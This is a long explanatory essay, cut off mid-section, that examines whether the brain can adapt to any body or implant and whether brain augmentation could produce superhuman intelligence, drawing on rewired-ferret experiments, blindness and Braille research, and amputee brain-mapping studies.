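# Whether human brains can adapt to any body or implant, and whether augmented people could reach superhuman intelligence

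## What the claim is, and how a brain controls a body

People can learn to control things that are not part of the body, such as bicycles and computer cursors driven by electrodes in the brain. Some scientists and entrepreneurs infer that the brain can adapt to almost any body or device. A few also argue that if the brain can incorporate new hardware, the right hardware could make people more intelligent than any human now alive. Superhuman intelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond that of the ablest people across most kinds of thinking, could then come from augmented people as well as from machines.

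The idea is older than most of the devices. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. One was a link between person and computer so intimate that the user could reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent. Vinge thought this was very likely a much easier route than building artificial intelligence (AI) from scratch, since the hardest problems are already solved in the human brain. Companies are now investing in the idea. Elon Musk founded Neuralink, a maker of brain implants, in 2016. According to Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine story about the company's first patient, Musk expects humans and machines to become one. In January 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it had taken a stake in a laboratory whose long-term mission is "bridging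 biological and artificial intelligence".

### The argument in four steps

Different people defend different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a general learner: the same tissue can learn to handle almost any kind of information.
2. It can therefore learn to use any body, sense or device.
3. Hardware connected to it can therefore become part of the person's thinking.
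4. Superhuman intelligence could therefore come from augmenting people.

Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. The cortex might be a general learner in infancy but too inflexible to master a new limb at forty. Someone might master the limb without any change in how they think. And a device might become part of a person's thinking but add only a slightly better memory.

David Eagleman, a neuroscientist who teaches at Stanford University and runs a company that makes sensory wristbands, accepts a bold version of the first two steps. In FUTURES Podcast's *Rewiring the Brain w/ David Eagleman*, an interview about the book *Livewired*, Eagleman called the cortex "a one trick pony" that will find a use for any data it receives, and said brains "just figure out whatever body they happen to be trapped in". One example is Faith, a dog born without front legs, who learned to walk upright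 on the back two. Another is a virtual-reality game in which players have a third arm growing from the chest, which they move by tilting the controllers in their two real hands. Within about three minutes, they can grab boxes with it pretty well.

These examples support step 2 better than step 1. Faith walked on legs that any dog's brain can already move, and the players drove the third arm with hand movements they had been making all their lives. A brain with quite specialised parts could do both. So success with a strange body is weak evidence that the cortex is a general learner, even though step 2 follows from step 1 in the argument.

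The entrepreneur Jacob Cannell argued in 2015 that the whole brain is a general-purpose learning system rather than a set of modules specified by genes. In *A Decade Later* (2025), Cannell's company presented the progress of trainable AI models as support. That progress shows that general learning systems can exist, but not that the cortex is one. In *A lightly-edited email conversation*, Adam Marblestone separated three things people might mean by a uniform cortex. Every area might perform the same computation; the areas might compute different things but share a learning rule, the procedure by which experience changes their connections; or they might share only a way of passing signals, while their circuits, learning rules and computations differ. Marblestone found shared signalling the most plausible and shared computation the least. If the areas share only signalling, a new device could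 send its data to any part of the cortex, but the circuits there could be built for something else.

Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the view of AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that the brain has a general learning part and a mostly hardwired part, which sets the goals and rewards that guide what the first part learns. If he is right, even a perfectly general learner would get little from a new device unless using it led to something the hardwired part rewards.

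Step 3 moves the argument from bodies to minds. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) starts from "a relatively unified cortical algorithm" and ends with an exocortex, a proposed artificial extension of the cortex, connected closely enough to work as part of the same mind. Eagleman's test of what belongs to a person is much looser. He says that anything that sends you data, or that you can control, comes to feel like part of you. A drone could pass that test without doing any of its pilot's thinking. Step 3 requires the hardware to take part in remembering, reasoning or deciding, and it is hard to see how even great skill with a drone would show that hardware could do that.

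On step 4, Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human kind of mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a different and better kind of mind. Later enthusiasts often skip this distinction. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. An implant that let people look things up faster would be weak superhumanity at best. If the attached computer supplied nearly all of the intelligence, the result would be a capable AI with a person connected to it, and augmenting the person would account for very little of that intelligence.

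### Signals in, signals out

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that pass signals to one another through hundreds of trillions of connections. Those figures come from *Livewired*, which Energy Skeptic's *Book review of "Livewired"* quotes at length. A neuron signals with spikes, electrical pulses that travel along its fibres. When a spike reaches a connection, it releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the next neuron more or less likely to produce a spike.

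Spikes from the eye are the same kind of event as spikes from the ear or the fingertip, and much of the case for step 1 rests on this fact. No light or sound gets inside the skull, so the cortex receives both as spikes, which a camera or a microphone could in principle also supply. But the particular routes by which spikes reach particular places also matter.

When you touch a coffee mug, receptors in the skin of your hand send spikes up the arm and spinal cord to the brainstem. The signal then goes to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and on to the primary somatosensory cortex, the main receiving area for touch. Signals from the face reach a neighbouring patch of the same cortex through a separate nerve and a separate part of the brainstem. Visual signals travel from the retina, at the back of the eye, to a different part of the thalamus and then to the primary visual cortex at the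 back of the head. Hearing has its own pathway too. The brain also has higher areas beyond these primary ones, and many of them combine several senses.

The primary sensory areas share a basic design. In each, input from the thalamus arrives in a middle layer of the cortex, local circuits amplify it, and active cells damp down their neighbours. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) uses this shared design to explain why one sensory area can sometimes do a little of another's work. The paper adds that the prefrontal cortex, which is at the front of the brain and important for planning, does not share it. This is a reason for caution about the whole argument, because most of the famous evidence for a flexible brain comes from sensory and motor areas, while the hoped-for gains are in thinking.

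To move the body, neurons in the motor cortex send spikes down long fibres to the brainstem and spinal cord, where other neurons make the muscles contract. Experimenters can map the motor cortex by passing a tiny current into one spot at a time. In a monkey, stimulating one spot moves a finger, and stimulating another moves the wrist or the shoulder. As the body moves, the senses send information about the result back to the brain. A person learning to ride a bicycle leans, feels and sees what happens, and then leans differently. Any new limb or device has to fit into this loop, with the brain sending commands and getting back some information about their effects.

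### Maps, and how use changes them

In many areas of cortex, neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring parts of the body, the visual field or the range of sound. Neuroscientists call this layout a cortical map. To map the hand, they typically touch each finger in turn and label each spot of cortex with the finger that evokes the strongest response there. These labels give the map sharp borders that the tissue lacks. A spot labelled "ring finger" may also respond quite well to the middle finger, so a border can shift when only the relative strength of existing responses has changed.

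Plasticity is any lasting change in the brain's connections or responses that comes from experience or injury. Under its best-known rule, the connection from one neuron to another grows stronger when the second spikes just after the first. Either the first neuron releases more neurotransmitter or the second grows more receptors for it. The rule is summarized as "neurons that fire together wire together." Eagleman uses it to explain where the body map comes from. Two patches of skin on the fingers are often active at the same time, as when a hand closes on a mug, so their neurons end up linked and close together. Neurons for the ring finger and the little toe, which are rarely active together, end up far apart.

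Experiments support part of this. When researchers stitched two of a monkey's fingers together, so that they always moved and felt things together, the border between the fingers' areas in the cortex blurred. But Makin and Krakauer, who review that work, note that the body map is largely in place by birth, even though there is very little to touch in the womb. In their view, genes lay out the map and experience adjusts it.

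How far the brain can adjust depends on age. A critical period is a stage of early life in which experience shapes a brain system far more than it can later. In the classic demonstration, from 1963, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel sewed shut one eye of newborn kittens just before the eyes would normally open, and left it closed for several months. After the eye was reopened, the kittens saw very badly with it. In the visual cortex on the side opposite that eye, the great majority of neurons responded only to the other eye. The same procedure had far less effect in an adult cat. A common explanation is that the young brain has not finished developing the mechanisms that later limit such changes, including the inhibitory circuits that hold activity steady.

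The people who might want an implant are mostly adults, and Sotala and Valpola accept that cortical areas lose much of their plasticity as they mature. They write that an adult who suffers damage to the area responsible for colour vision can lose colour vision permanently, whereas a small child with the same damage most likely would not. They think this is because the adult's cortical areas have already specialised through learning, so they still believe that these areas share a common algorithm. Even if they are right about the cause, most implants would have to work with an adult's less plastic cortex.

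### Three kinds of adaptation

"The brain adapts" can mean at least three different things, and arguments about augmentation slide between them easily.

One is learning a skill with existing circuits. A new typist hunts for each key and thinks about each finger, but after some months can type with hardly any attention to either. Connections in the brain have changed, but the same areas still control the hands.

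Another is a change in how strongly an area responds to signals it already receives. Doctors treat a child's lazy eye by patching the good eye. Most neurons in the visual cortex get some input from both eyes, and patching can make them respond more strongly to the weak one. Makin and Krakauer accept that this can sharpen the weak eye's vision, though they find no strong evidence that the gain lasts.

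The most dramatic possibility is cortical reorganisation, in which a brain area takes on a job it did not have before. A blind person reading Braille would be an everyday example if their visual cortex had become an area for identifying raised dots by touch. Makin and Krakauer set three conditions for reorganisation. The area must receive a new kind of input (or, in motor cortex, produce a new kind of output), it must perform a computation that it does not perform in an ordinary brain, and the rest of the brain must use the result in behaviour. They conclude that no well-known case meets all three conditions, while Eagleman treats such takeovers as routine.

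Ordinary skill learning is enough for much of step 2, as the typist shows. The strong form of step 1, that any patch of cortex can learn anything, requires areas that can change function.

### Restoring and augmenting

A device can restore a function that a person has lost or never had, or it can augment a healthy person by giving them an ability beyond the normal human range. A cochlear implant is an example of restoration, because it stimulates the hearing nerve so that deaf people can follow speech. A wristband that let its wearer feel infrared light would be an augmentation.

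A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and feeds it to a decoder, a program that turns the recording into a command such as a cursor movement or a word. Other BCIs stimulate the brain to send information in, and some do both.

In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Seth (2024) distinguishes the medical uses of BCIs from their possible use to improve healthy minds. Public claims often conflate the two. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) reported Musk's talk of "superhuman cybernetic abilities", but the feats it listed would all restore lost functions: speech for people who cannot speak, sight for people who have lost their eyes or optic nerves, and walking for the paralysed.

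Makin and Krakauer argue that restoring a sense or a movement depends on the original pathways surviving to some degree, and that they often do. The hearing system, for example, develops in working order even in animals born deaf, which helps explain why cochlear implants succeed. An augmenting device, by contrast, has to use a pathway that a healthy person already uses for something else. Makin and Krakauer expect that there will be fewer opportunities to do this than engineers have supposed, and that it will require extensive training.

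## Ferrets whose eyes were connected to the hearing part of the brain

The best evidence that the cortex is a general learner comes from ferrets that saw using their auditory cortex, the brain's main hearing area. Mriganka Sur, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and successive colleagues raised these animals from the 1980s onwards. The ferrets' auditory cortex came to resemble visual cortex in several respects. If genes fitted each area of cortex for one sense only, visual signals would have been useless there.

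### The operation

Ferrets suit this work because they are born very immature. On the day after birth, the fibres that will carry signals from the thalamus into the cortex are still underneath it.

In a normal ferret, fibres from the retina go to the visual thalamus and to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps aim the eyes and head. Signals from the ears reach the auditory thalamus through a different part of the midbrain.

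The surgeons destroyed the superior colliculus, so many of the growing retinal fibres lost their usual destination. They also cut the fibres that bring sound to the auditory thalamus, depriving its cells of their main input. The retinal fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus and formed connections there. In newborn hamsters, damage to the superior colliculus alone mainly increased the eye's connections to places that already received a few, such as a secondary visual part of the thalamus, where they increased fourfold. But combining the two injuries produced robust new connections to the auditory thalamus, according to the review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*.

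The experimenters did not operate on the auditory cortex or the fibres running to it from the auditory thalamus. They changed only the signals those fibres carried. An edge moving across the retina excites one row of neighbouring cells after another, and this kind of pattern now reached the auditory cortex while its circuits were still forming.

### A visual map in the hearing cortex

The cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, sorts sounds by frequency along its length. In the auditory cortex, the preferred pitch therefore rises along one axis and stays much the same along the other. The retina, by contrast, is a two-dimensional sheet. Yet *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reported in 1990 that the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets contained an orderly map of the retina, and so of visual space.

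The fibres from the thalamus could not have produced such a neat map by themselves. They spread widely through the auditory cortex and overlap, so a cell there has physical connections from many parts of the retina. Sur (2015), in *Cortical Development*, argues that the cortex selected among these connections by the timing of their activity. Inputs from neighbouring points on the retina tend to fire together, which strengthens their connections to the same cell, so each cell came to respond to one small region.

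Many cells in the visual cortex respond best to an edge at a particular angle and hardly at all to an edge at right angles to it, a selectivity that their inputs mostly lack. Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, recorded from single cells in rewired auditory cortex and found orientation selectivity to about the same degree as in normal visual cortex. The rewired cells responded more weakly than normal visual cells, though, and each covered a larger part of the visual field.

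In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) asked whether the cells also had the usual layout. In normal visual cortex, cells that prefer the same angle sit together in patches, and the patches for all angles meet at points called pinwheels, like slices of a cake. The study used 17 ferrets, six of them rewired. The researchers showed striped patterns to four of the rewired animals and three normal ones while filming the exposed cortex, because active tissue reflects slightly less light.

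The rewired auditory cortex had patches and pinwheels. In two ferrets that had not had the operation, the same area did not respond to stripes. Rewired cells were as sharply tuned to their preferred angle as cells in normal visual cortex, and fired about as fast. But the rewired cortex had only 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less regularly spaced.

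The connections within the cortex had changed as well. When the researchers injected a tracer at one spot in normal visual cortex, they found about 12 clusters of cells that sent fibres there. In normal auditory cortex they found about four, mostly along a single band. Rewired auditory cortex had about 12, spread out in the direction typical of visual cortex, though the clusters were larger than those in visual cortex. So the eye's signals had changed the tissue a good deal without turning it into ordinary visual cortex. In MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur said that input from the environment does not "write on a blank slate".

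### Did the ferrets see or hear the light?

Cells in the auditory cortex could respond to stripes without the ferrets seeing anything. The rest of the brain might have ignored the cells' signals, or the ferrets might have heard them as noises. There was good reason to expect noises. If you press gently on a closed eyelid, you see flashes because the pressure excites the retina and the brain treats any signal from the retina as light. By the same logic, any activity in the auditory cortex should be heard as sound. People had generally assumed this, according to the lab of Sarah Pallas, who began the behavioural work on the ferrets.

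Laurie von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested the assumption with ferrets they had rewired in only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, so these animals had ordinary vision on one side and rewired vision on the other. The researchers trained them to go to one spout for a reward after a light and to another after a sound, showing the lights only on the side with ordinary vision. When the researchers then showed a light on the rewired side, the ferrets went to the "light" spout.

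That result would have meant much less if both hemispheres had been rewired. The researchers would have had to teach the task through rewired vision, and a ferret that heard each flash as an odd buzz could have learned to go to the "light" spout whenever it heard the buzz. The half-rewired ferrets had learned the rule from ordinary sight, and they treated a flash that activated the auditory cortex as a light, even though they could have treated it as a sound.

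Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), a post on a psychology and neuroscience blog, concludes that the ferrets experienced the stimulus as visual. The test supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because it shows only which of two categories they put the light in. The ferrets had also grown up with both kinds of vision. Anything that crossed in front of them passed from one kind to the other, so they had many chances to learn that both sets of signals came from the same objects.

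Some retinal fibres in the rewired hemisphere still reached the visual thalamus, so the ferrets could have been seeing with ordinary visual cortex. Destroying that route made little difference to their responses. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex left them largely unable to respond to lights on that side, although they still responded to sounds. The ferrets were therefore using the auditory cortex to see, and could tell coarser stripes from finer ones with it, but their sight was less sharp than normal.

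Yuting Mao, working with Pallas, later found that rewiring also impaired what remained of the auditory cortex's response to sound. Giving a healthy person an extra sense could similarly impair an existing one, because that person's cortex is already in use.

### Hamsters, tadpoles and frogs

Rewiring has had similar effects in hamsters, so the result is not peculiar to ferrets. The neuroscientist Gerald Schneider had pioneered this kind of surgery in hamsters, and Douglas Frost later directed their retinal fibres to the auditory thalamus or to the part of the thalamus that handles touch. Cells in the corresponding areas of cortex came to respond to visual stimuli. In 2000, Frost and colleagues reported that rewired hamsters could learn to tell visual patterns apart. Sur writes that the hamsters' auditory cells resembled normal visual cells even more closely than the ferrets' did, and that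 some responded to both light and sound. Izraeli (2002) did the reverse experiment by removing hamsters' eyes, after which sound activated visual areas that had lost their normal input.

In 2013, Douglas Blackiston and Michael Levin of Tufts University grafted developing eyes onto the tails of frog embryos and removed the embryos' own eyes. None of the new optic nerves reached the brain directly. Some grew into the spinal cord, and others ended elsewhere in the body. The researchers later put the tadpoles in a dish lit partly red and partly blue, and gave them a mild shock whenever they entered the red part. About a fifth of the tadpoles whose new eye had connected to the spinal cord learned to avoid red.

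That is remarkable, but the tadpole only had to distinguish two colours of light, not work out where anything was. In the 1940s, the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry had tested location by turning the eyes of frogs and newts upside down in their sockets. The frogs struck downwards at a fly above them and backwards at a fly in front. Even with practice, the animals never corrected their aim.

In some animals Sperry also cut the optic nerve, which regrows in frogs and newts. The fibres grew back to their old places, and the frogs kept missing their prey. If use determined the connections, the fibres should have regrown into an arrangement that worked with the rotated eye. Sperry inferred that retinal fibres and their targets carry matching chemical labels, so a fibre from the top of the retina finds the same target even after the eye is rotated.

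Frogs do not have a cortex like a mammal's, so the experiment cannot refute a theory of the cortex, but it does count against the broader claim that any brain will learn to use whatever body it has. Frogs' visual systems can still change somewhat. When researchers gave frogs a third eye, so that one side of the midbrain received fibres from two eyes, the fibres sorted into alternating stripes, one set for each eye, which normal frogs do not have. Experience or activity can evidently produce a new arrangement in one part of a system while leaving errors in another part uncorrected.

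Ferrets also have a good deal of inborn brain wiring. In normal ferrets, fibres carrying signals from the two eyes separate into columns in the visual cortex, and neuroscientists had long thought that this separation required activity from the eyes. Later in 2000, researchers at Duke University found that the columns form soon after the fibres arrive, before the eyes open. Duke Health's *Duke Study Indicates that Brain Wiring is Largely Inborn* summarises their view that experience mainly preserves and strengthens existing connections. The two results are compatible because the Duke team studied how a cortex develops with its usual inputs, while Sur's team studied how much it can change with unusual ones.

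### One algorithm for the whole cortex

The ferret experiments seem to support an older theory. In 1978, the American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex runs on one basic procedure. Its areas look much alike under a microscope, with similar kinds of cells in similar layers. Mountcastle argued that they do different jobs because they have different connections. On this view, visual cortex is visual only because its signals come from the eyes. The ferret operation is close to an ideal test of this theory because it sends signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex.

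Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* takes the idea further. Cannell argues that evolution supplies the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that all the mind's significant abilities are learned on top of these. If he is right, a patch of cortex could in principle learn anything for which it gets suitable signals and rewards. Advocates of an exocortex cite the ferrets for this reason.

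The ferret experiments rule out one rival theory, that genes give each sensory area a fixed program that works for only one sense. They also suggest that auditory and visual cortex share a learning rule, since the auditory cortex built circuits like those in visual cortex when it received input from the eyes. It is much harder to conclude from them that cortex can learn anything.

Age is one difficulty, because the operation relies on fibres that are still growing and a cortex that has not yet received its normal input, a stage that human brains pass before birth. Sur describes experiments that show how quickly tissue becomes committed, in which researchers grafted developing visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch area. If they took the tissue before about day 16 of a pregnancy that lasts roughly 22 days, it connected to the touch part of the thalamus and could form "barrels", the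 clusters of cells that each serve one whisker. Later grafts were already committed to visual connections. Outputs became fixed even sooner. Visual cortex from a 12-day embryo, when grafted into the frontal area, could send fibres to the spinal cord, as the tissue around it does. Tissue from a 14-day embryo sent them to the midbrain, as visual cortex normally does.

An implant avoids part of this problem, because electrodes can deliver signals to adult cortex without fibres having to grow there. But the adult circuits would still have to reorganise around those signals, as the newborn ferrets' circuits did, and the ferret experiments provide no evidence that adult circuits can do this.

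The existing wiring also affected the result. The retina processed the image before any signal left the eye, and the auditory thalamus relayed the signals through its existing connections. The cortical circuits that formed were intermediate between visual and auditory ones. Auditory cortex probably has built-in limits as a visual processor, but some of the crudeness of the map could have come from the signals it received. Sharma and colleagues point out that most of this new input came from a different class of retinal cell from those that supply normal visual cortex. The map might therefore have been crude even if cortex were entirely uniform.

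I find the similarity between sight and hearing a more serious problem for the general theory.

Vision and hearing both begin with a sheet or strip of receptors in which neighbours tend to be active together, and both need circuits that pick out contrasts and changes. They may even need the same detectors. An edge in an image is a slanted line across two dimensions of space, and a rising note is one across frequency and time, so a circuit that can learn to detect one could plausibly learn to detect the other. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur suggested that primary sensory areas might perform "similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". The Pallas lab extends this similarity to cortical areas in general, but the experiments did not test that broader claim.

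In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer deny that brain areas take on new jobs, but they agree that the ferrets' auditory cortex received a new kind of input and developed new responses, namely the orientation map. They also call the lesion experiment a powerful demonstration that the area drove visual behaviour. They object that the behaviour only required the animals to detect a light. Any primary sensory area can detect a signal, so the ferrets were applying an old computation to a new input, and nothing they did depended on the orientation map.

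This somewhat understates what the animals could do. The ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, and Frost's hamsters could tell patterns apart, which takes more than noticing that a light has come on. But the ferret experiments did not show that the animals used their new map to judge the angle of an edge. Makin and Krakauer appeal to the shared design of the sensory areas, which explains most of the evidence without assuming that cortex has an unlimited ability to learn.

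The ferret experiments leave open whether the operation would have worked if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is organized differently from the auditory cortex. Even if it had, it would have shown only that tissue normally used for planning can learn to process visual signals. Augmenting intelligence requires something closer to the reverse, with new tissue or hardware learning to plan and reason, and no organ supplies orderly signals for that as the retina does for vision.

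## What happens to the brain areas of people who lose sight or an arm

Blindness and amputation cut part of the cortex off from its usual signals, as surgery did in the ferrets. Newer studies, especially of amputees, suggest that the area can keep its old organisation for decades afterwards. Before these studies, most neuroscientists had believed for decades that other senses or other parts of the body take over the area. If such takeovers happen in adults, their cortex might also have room for a new device.

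### Braille in the visual cortex

Each Braille character is a pattern of one to six raised dots, which blind people read with a fingertip. In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Norihiro Sadato and colleagues used positron emission tomography (PET) to look for the parts of the brain that do this. PET uses a radioactive tracer to measure blood flow, which rises where the brain is active. *Neural networks for Braille reading by the blind* (1998) describes eight fluent readers, blind from early in life, who felt strings of eight Braille letters and decided whether each string was a word. Their primary visual cortex was active whichever hand they used.

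The team also asked six other blind people and ten sighted people to distinguish simpler patterns, such as angles and widths, by touch. Visual areas that normally distinguish shapes were more active in the blind group than in the sighted group, and a secondary touch area was less active. In an earlier experiment, the visual cortex did not respond when people touched something without having to judge it, so it was not reacting to every kind of touch.

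A scan cannot show whether the activity helps anyone to read. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which uses magnetic pulses from a coil held over the scalp to briefly disrupt the cortex beneath. According to *Against cortical reorganisation*, pulses over the back of the head doubled blind readers' errors in Braille, compared with pulses fired into the air. *How the Blind "See" Braille* (Sadato, 2005) adds that such pulses did not disturb sighted people's sense of touch. In 1999, Cohen's team found no effect in people who had become blind late. Similarly, in Sadato's scans, judging shapes by touch activated the primary visual cortex only in people who had lost their sight before the age of 16, though it also activated higher visual areas in people who went blind later.

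Makin and Krakauer are suspicious of the TMS result because pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the hand area of the touch cortex did, which is odd if the visual cortex is only assisting. The effects of repeated pulses also spread to connected areas. Separately, a fluent Braille reader who had been blind from birth suddenly lost the ability to read Braille after damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain. This case makes it hard to dismiss the visual cortex's activity as a by-product, although the damage may have extended well beyond the primary visual cortex.

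Ptito, Fumal and colleagues (2008) applied single magnetic pulses over the visual cortex of sighted people and blind Braille readers in *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers*. The sighted people reported only flashes of light, but some of the blind readers felt touches on their fingers, and the spots that produced these touches formed an orderly map of the fingers. So the visual cortex can produce a different kind of experience in a blind person, unless the pulses reached the touch cortex indirectly.

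Touch probably reaches the visual cortex by a different route from the one in the ferrets. Sadato points out that signals from the eyes and the skin stay separate in the thalamus, and that each side of the thalamus supplies only its own hemisphere. Yet touch on the right hand activates the visual cortex in both hemispheres. He therefore suspects that the signals travel through higher areas that already combine the senses, then back down to the primary visual cortex. Sighted people seem to use such downward connections when they picture something.

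Even people who had recently gone blind and had never learned Braille used higher visual areas to judge shapes by touch. Losing sight may simply have strengthened a pathway they already had.

### Words and sums

The visual cortex of people born blind also responds to language and arithmetic. This is harder to explain than its response to Braille, because reading Braille involves recognizing shapes, which visual cortex does in everyone.

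In one experiment that Sadato reviews, nine people who had been blind since early childhood and nine sighted people heard a noun and had to answer with a suitable verb, such as "eat" for "apple". Just after each noun, the researchers applied a half-second burst of magnetic pulses. The blind group's error rate was about 16% when the pulses targeted the primary visual cortex, compared with about 10% for a sham burst. The sighted group's error rate barely changed. Most of the extra errors were mistakes of meaning, such as "jump" for "apple", so the pulses had not merely made it harder to hear or speak.

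*Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews many more results of this kind. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds more strongly to sentences with complicated grammar than to simpler ones, and people with stronger responses tend to do better on grammatical tasks. It also responds to mental arithmetic, and the response varies with the difficulty of the problem. Its links to other brain areas differ too. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (2026) compared 30 blind adults with 50 sighted ones. In the blind adults, activity in the primary visual cortex was more closely correlated with activity in the prefrontal cortex than with activity in the hearing, touch and movement areas, while the reverse was true in the sighted adults.

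This is the best human evidence that sensory cortex can take part in thinking, so it is the most relevant to an exocortex. There is even a hint of a benefit, because in one study blind people had better verbal memory than sighted people, and those who remembered the most had the most activity in their primary visual cortex. But the known advantages are in particular skills that blind people use constantly, and nobody has found that people born blind far outperform everyone else at thinking. They should if all their visual cortex could be turned over to reasoning and memory at full strength, since more than a third of a primate's cortex is associated with vision.

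Practice could account for much of blind people's advantage in touch. In one study, blind people were better than sighted people at judging fine ridges and patterns with a fingertip, but the sighted participants did about as well after up to four days of training. Three people born without eyes had much better touch than the average sighted person, yet still scored within the normal range. Their finger maps in the touch cortex were no larger or more distinct than sighted people's.

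Xiao and colleagues describe two main explanations of what visual areas do in blind people. The first is that each area keeps its function but gets its information from another sense. An area that tracks moving objects in sighted people tracks moving sounds in blind people, and an area that recognises body shapes by sight also responds when a blind person feels a model of a hand. The second is that cortex is "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, so a visual area that receives no visual signals can become an area for language or arithmetic. The first explanation fits the results for shape, motion and location very well, but it doesn't easily explain the results for grammar.

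### When sight arrives late

Touch and language do not seem to take over a blind child's visual cortex permanently. Surgeons have operated on children as old as 12 who were born with dense cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Once the cataracts were removed, the children could see something immediately. They also saw the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal lines drawn across converging railway tracks look unequal. The illusion depends on the angle of the tracks, so the children were already combining different parts of the picture in the ordinary way.

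Their sight was still incomplete. *Anatomical and Functional Impacts of Congenital Bilateral Visual Deprivation* (2024), a review, notes that early deprivation most harms the aspects of vision that normally mature last. A child who gains sight at 12 has missed the years when those abilities usually form.

The same review notes that a deprived eye ends up with worse vision if the other eye could see than if both were deprived. This suggests that competition from a working eye does more damage than disuse. Touch and hearing appear to compete much more weakly for the visual cortex, since people blind from birth can still gain some sight years later.

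Makin and Krakauer consider the cataract operations perhaps the most striking evidence against a takeover. However, some light may have passed through the cataracts and kept the visual circuits working. Makin and Krakauer respond by citing a study of fish in which visual circuits formed without any activity during development, but fish lack a cortex like ours. A visual cortex that can still process sight might also have acquired another function. The operations are therefore evidence against a complete and irreversible takeover, but they leave open whether a blind child's visual cortex helps process language.

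### Monkey maps and phantom hands

Most people who lose an arm lose it as adults, so amputation is a better guide to what an adult's brain can do. The older account of how the brain responds to amputation began with studies of monkeys.

In the early 1980s, the American neuroscientist Michael Merzenich and colleagues mapped the touch cortex of adult monkeys after removing a finger or cutting a nerve. After a monkey lost its middle finger, that finger's patch of cortex responded to the index and ring fingers. After the researchers cut the nerve that serves much of the palm, the nerve's patch of cortex responded to the back of the hand. Most of this second change appeared immediately. The cells at first responded to large, overlapping areas of skin, but over the next few months these areas shrank and formed an orderly map.

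Such shifts were small, and neuroscientists came to think that cortex could reorganise over no more than about two millimetres. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes the study that overturned this limit. In 1991, Pons and colleagues studied monkeys that had no feeling in one arm because surgeons had cut its sensory nerves. Touching the face now activated the entire arm area, a strip 10 to 14 millimetres long. The researchers called this change "massive cortical reorganization".

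At about the same time, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran reported that some amputees felt a touch on the lower face as a touch on the missing hand. The face and hand areas are next to each other in the cortex, so it seemed that signals from the face had moved into the hand area while the rest of the brain still interpreted activity there as touch on the hand. In 1995, Herta Flor and colleagues linked altered maps in the touch cortex to pain in the missing limb. Many researchers concluded that the reorganisation caused the pain and that treatment should try to reverse it.

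Later evidence has challenged each part of this account. In the monkeys, the hand area of the cortex kept responding to the face when researchers silenced the face area, but stopped when they silenced the hand's relay in the brainstem. Signals from the face were evidently crossing over far below the cortex and then travelling up the hand's old route. This crossover changed what reached the hand area, but it did not require new connections within the cortex.

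The evidence for phantom touches turned out to be weaker. Experimenters had usually touched an amputee's face and asked what they felt in the missing hand, which can encourage people to report a touch just to be helpful. Later researchers also touched other parts of the body, suggested sensations in the intact hand, or tested people who had never lost a limb. With these controls, amputees reported touches in the phantom hand no more often than they did in their intact hand, or than other people did. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (Makin, Scholz and colleagues, 2015) also found that phantom pain in people who had lost an arm was unrelated to how much the brain's map of the body had shifted.

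The missing hand's map also turned out to be intact. Many amputees can still try to move a phantom finger and feel it move. In *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (2016), Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues scanned amputees' brains with a very powerful scanner while they did this. They found separate areas for the individual fingers decades after the amputation. Earlier researchers had missed these areas because they stimulated only the remaining body parts.

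A nerve operation shows how persistent these labels can be. When an accident has torn the nerves of an arm, surgeons can connect nerves from between the ribs to one of the arm's nerves. *Somatosensory Misalignment* (2026) cites a series of 176 patients who had this operation, most of whom came to feel sensations in the chest instead of the arm, or the reverse. Some feeling in the arm itself began to appear about six years after surgery. Sensation switched completely from chest to arm in only three patients, who were 3, 4 and 8 years old when they had the operation. This is perhaps the closest human parallel to the ferret operation, because the surgeons gave an old pathway a new source of signals. In adults, the brain mostly seems to keep treating that pathway as the chest's.

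### Three people scanned before and after losing an arm

Comparing amputees with other people cannot show whether an amputee's map has changed, because a normal-looking map of the missing hand might still differ from the one that person had before. For *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues therefore scanned the same people before and after surgery. They spent seven years looking in British hospitals for patients due to lose a hand or arm. Of 18 candidates, they could scan six before surgery, and three of those completed the study.

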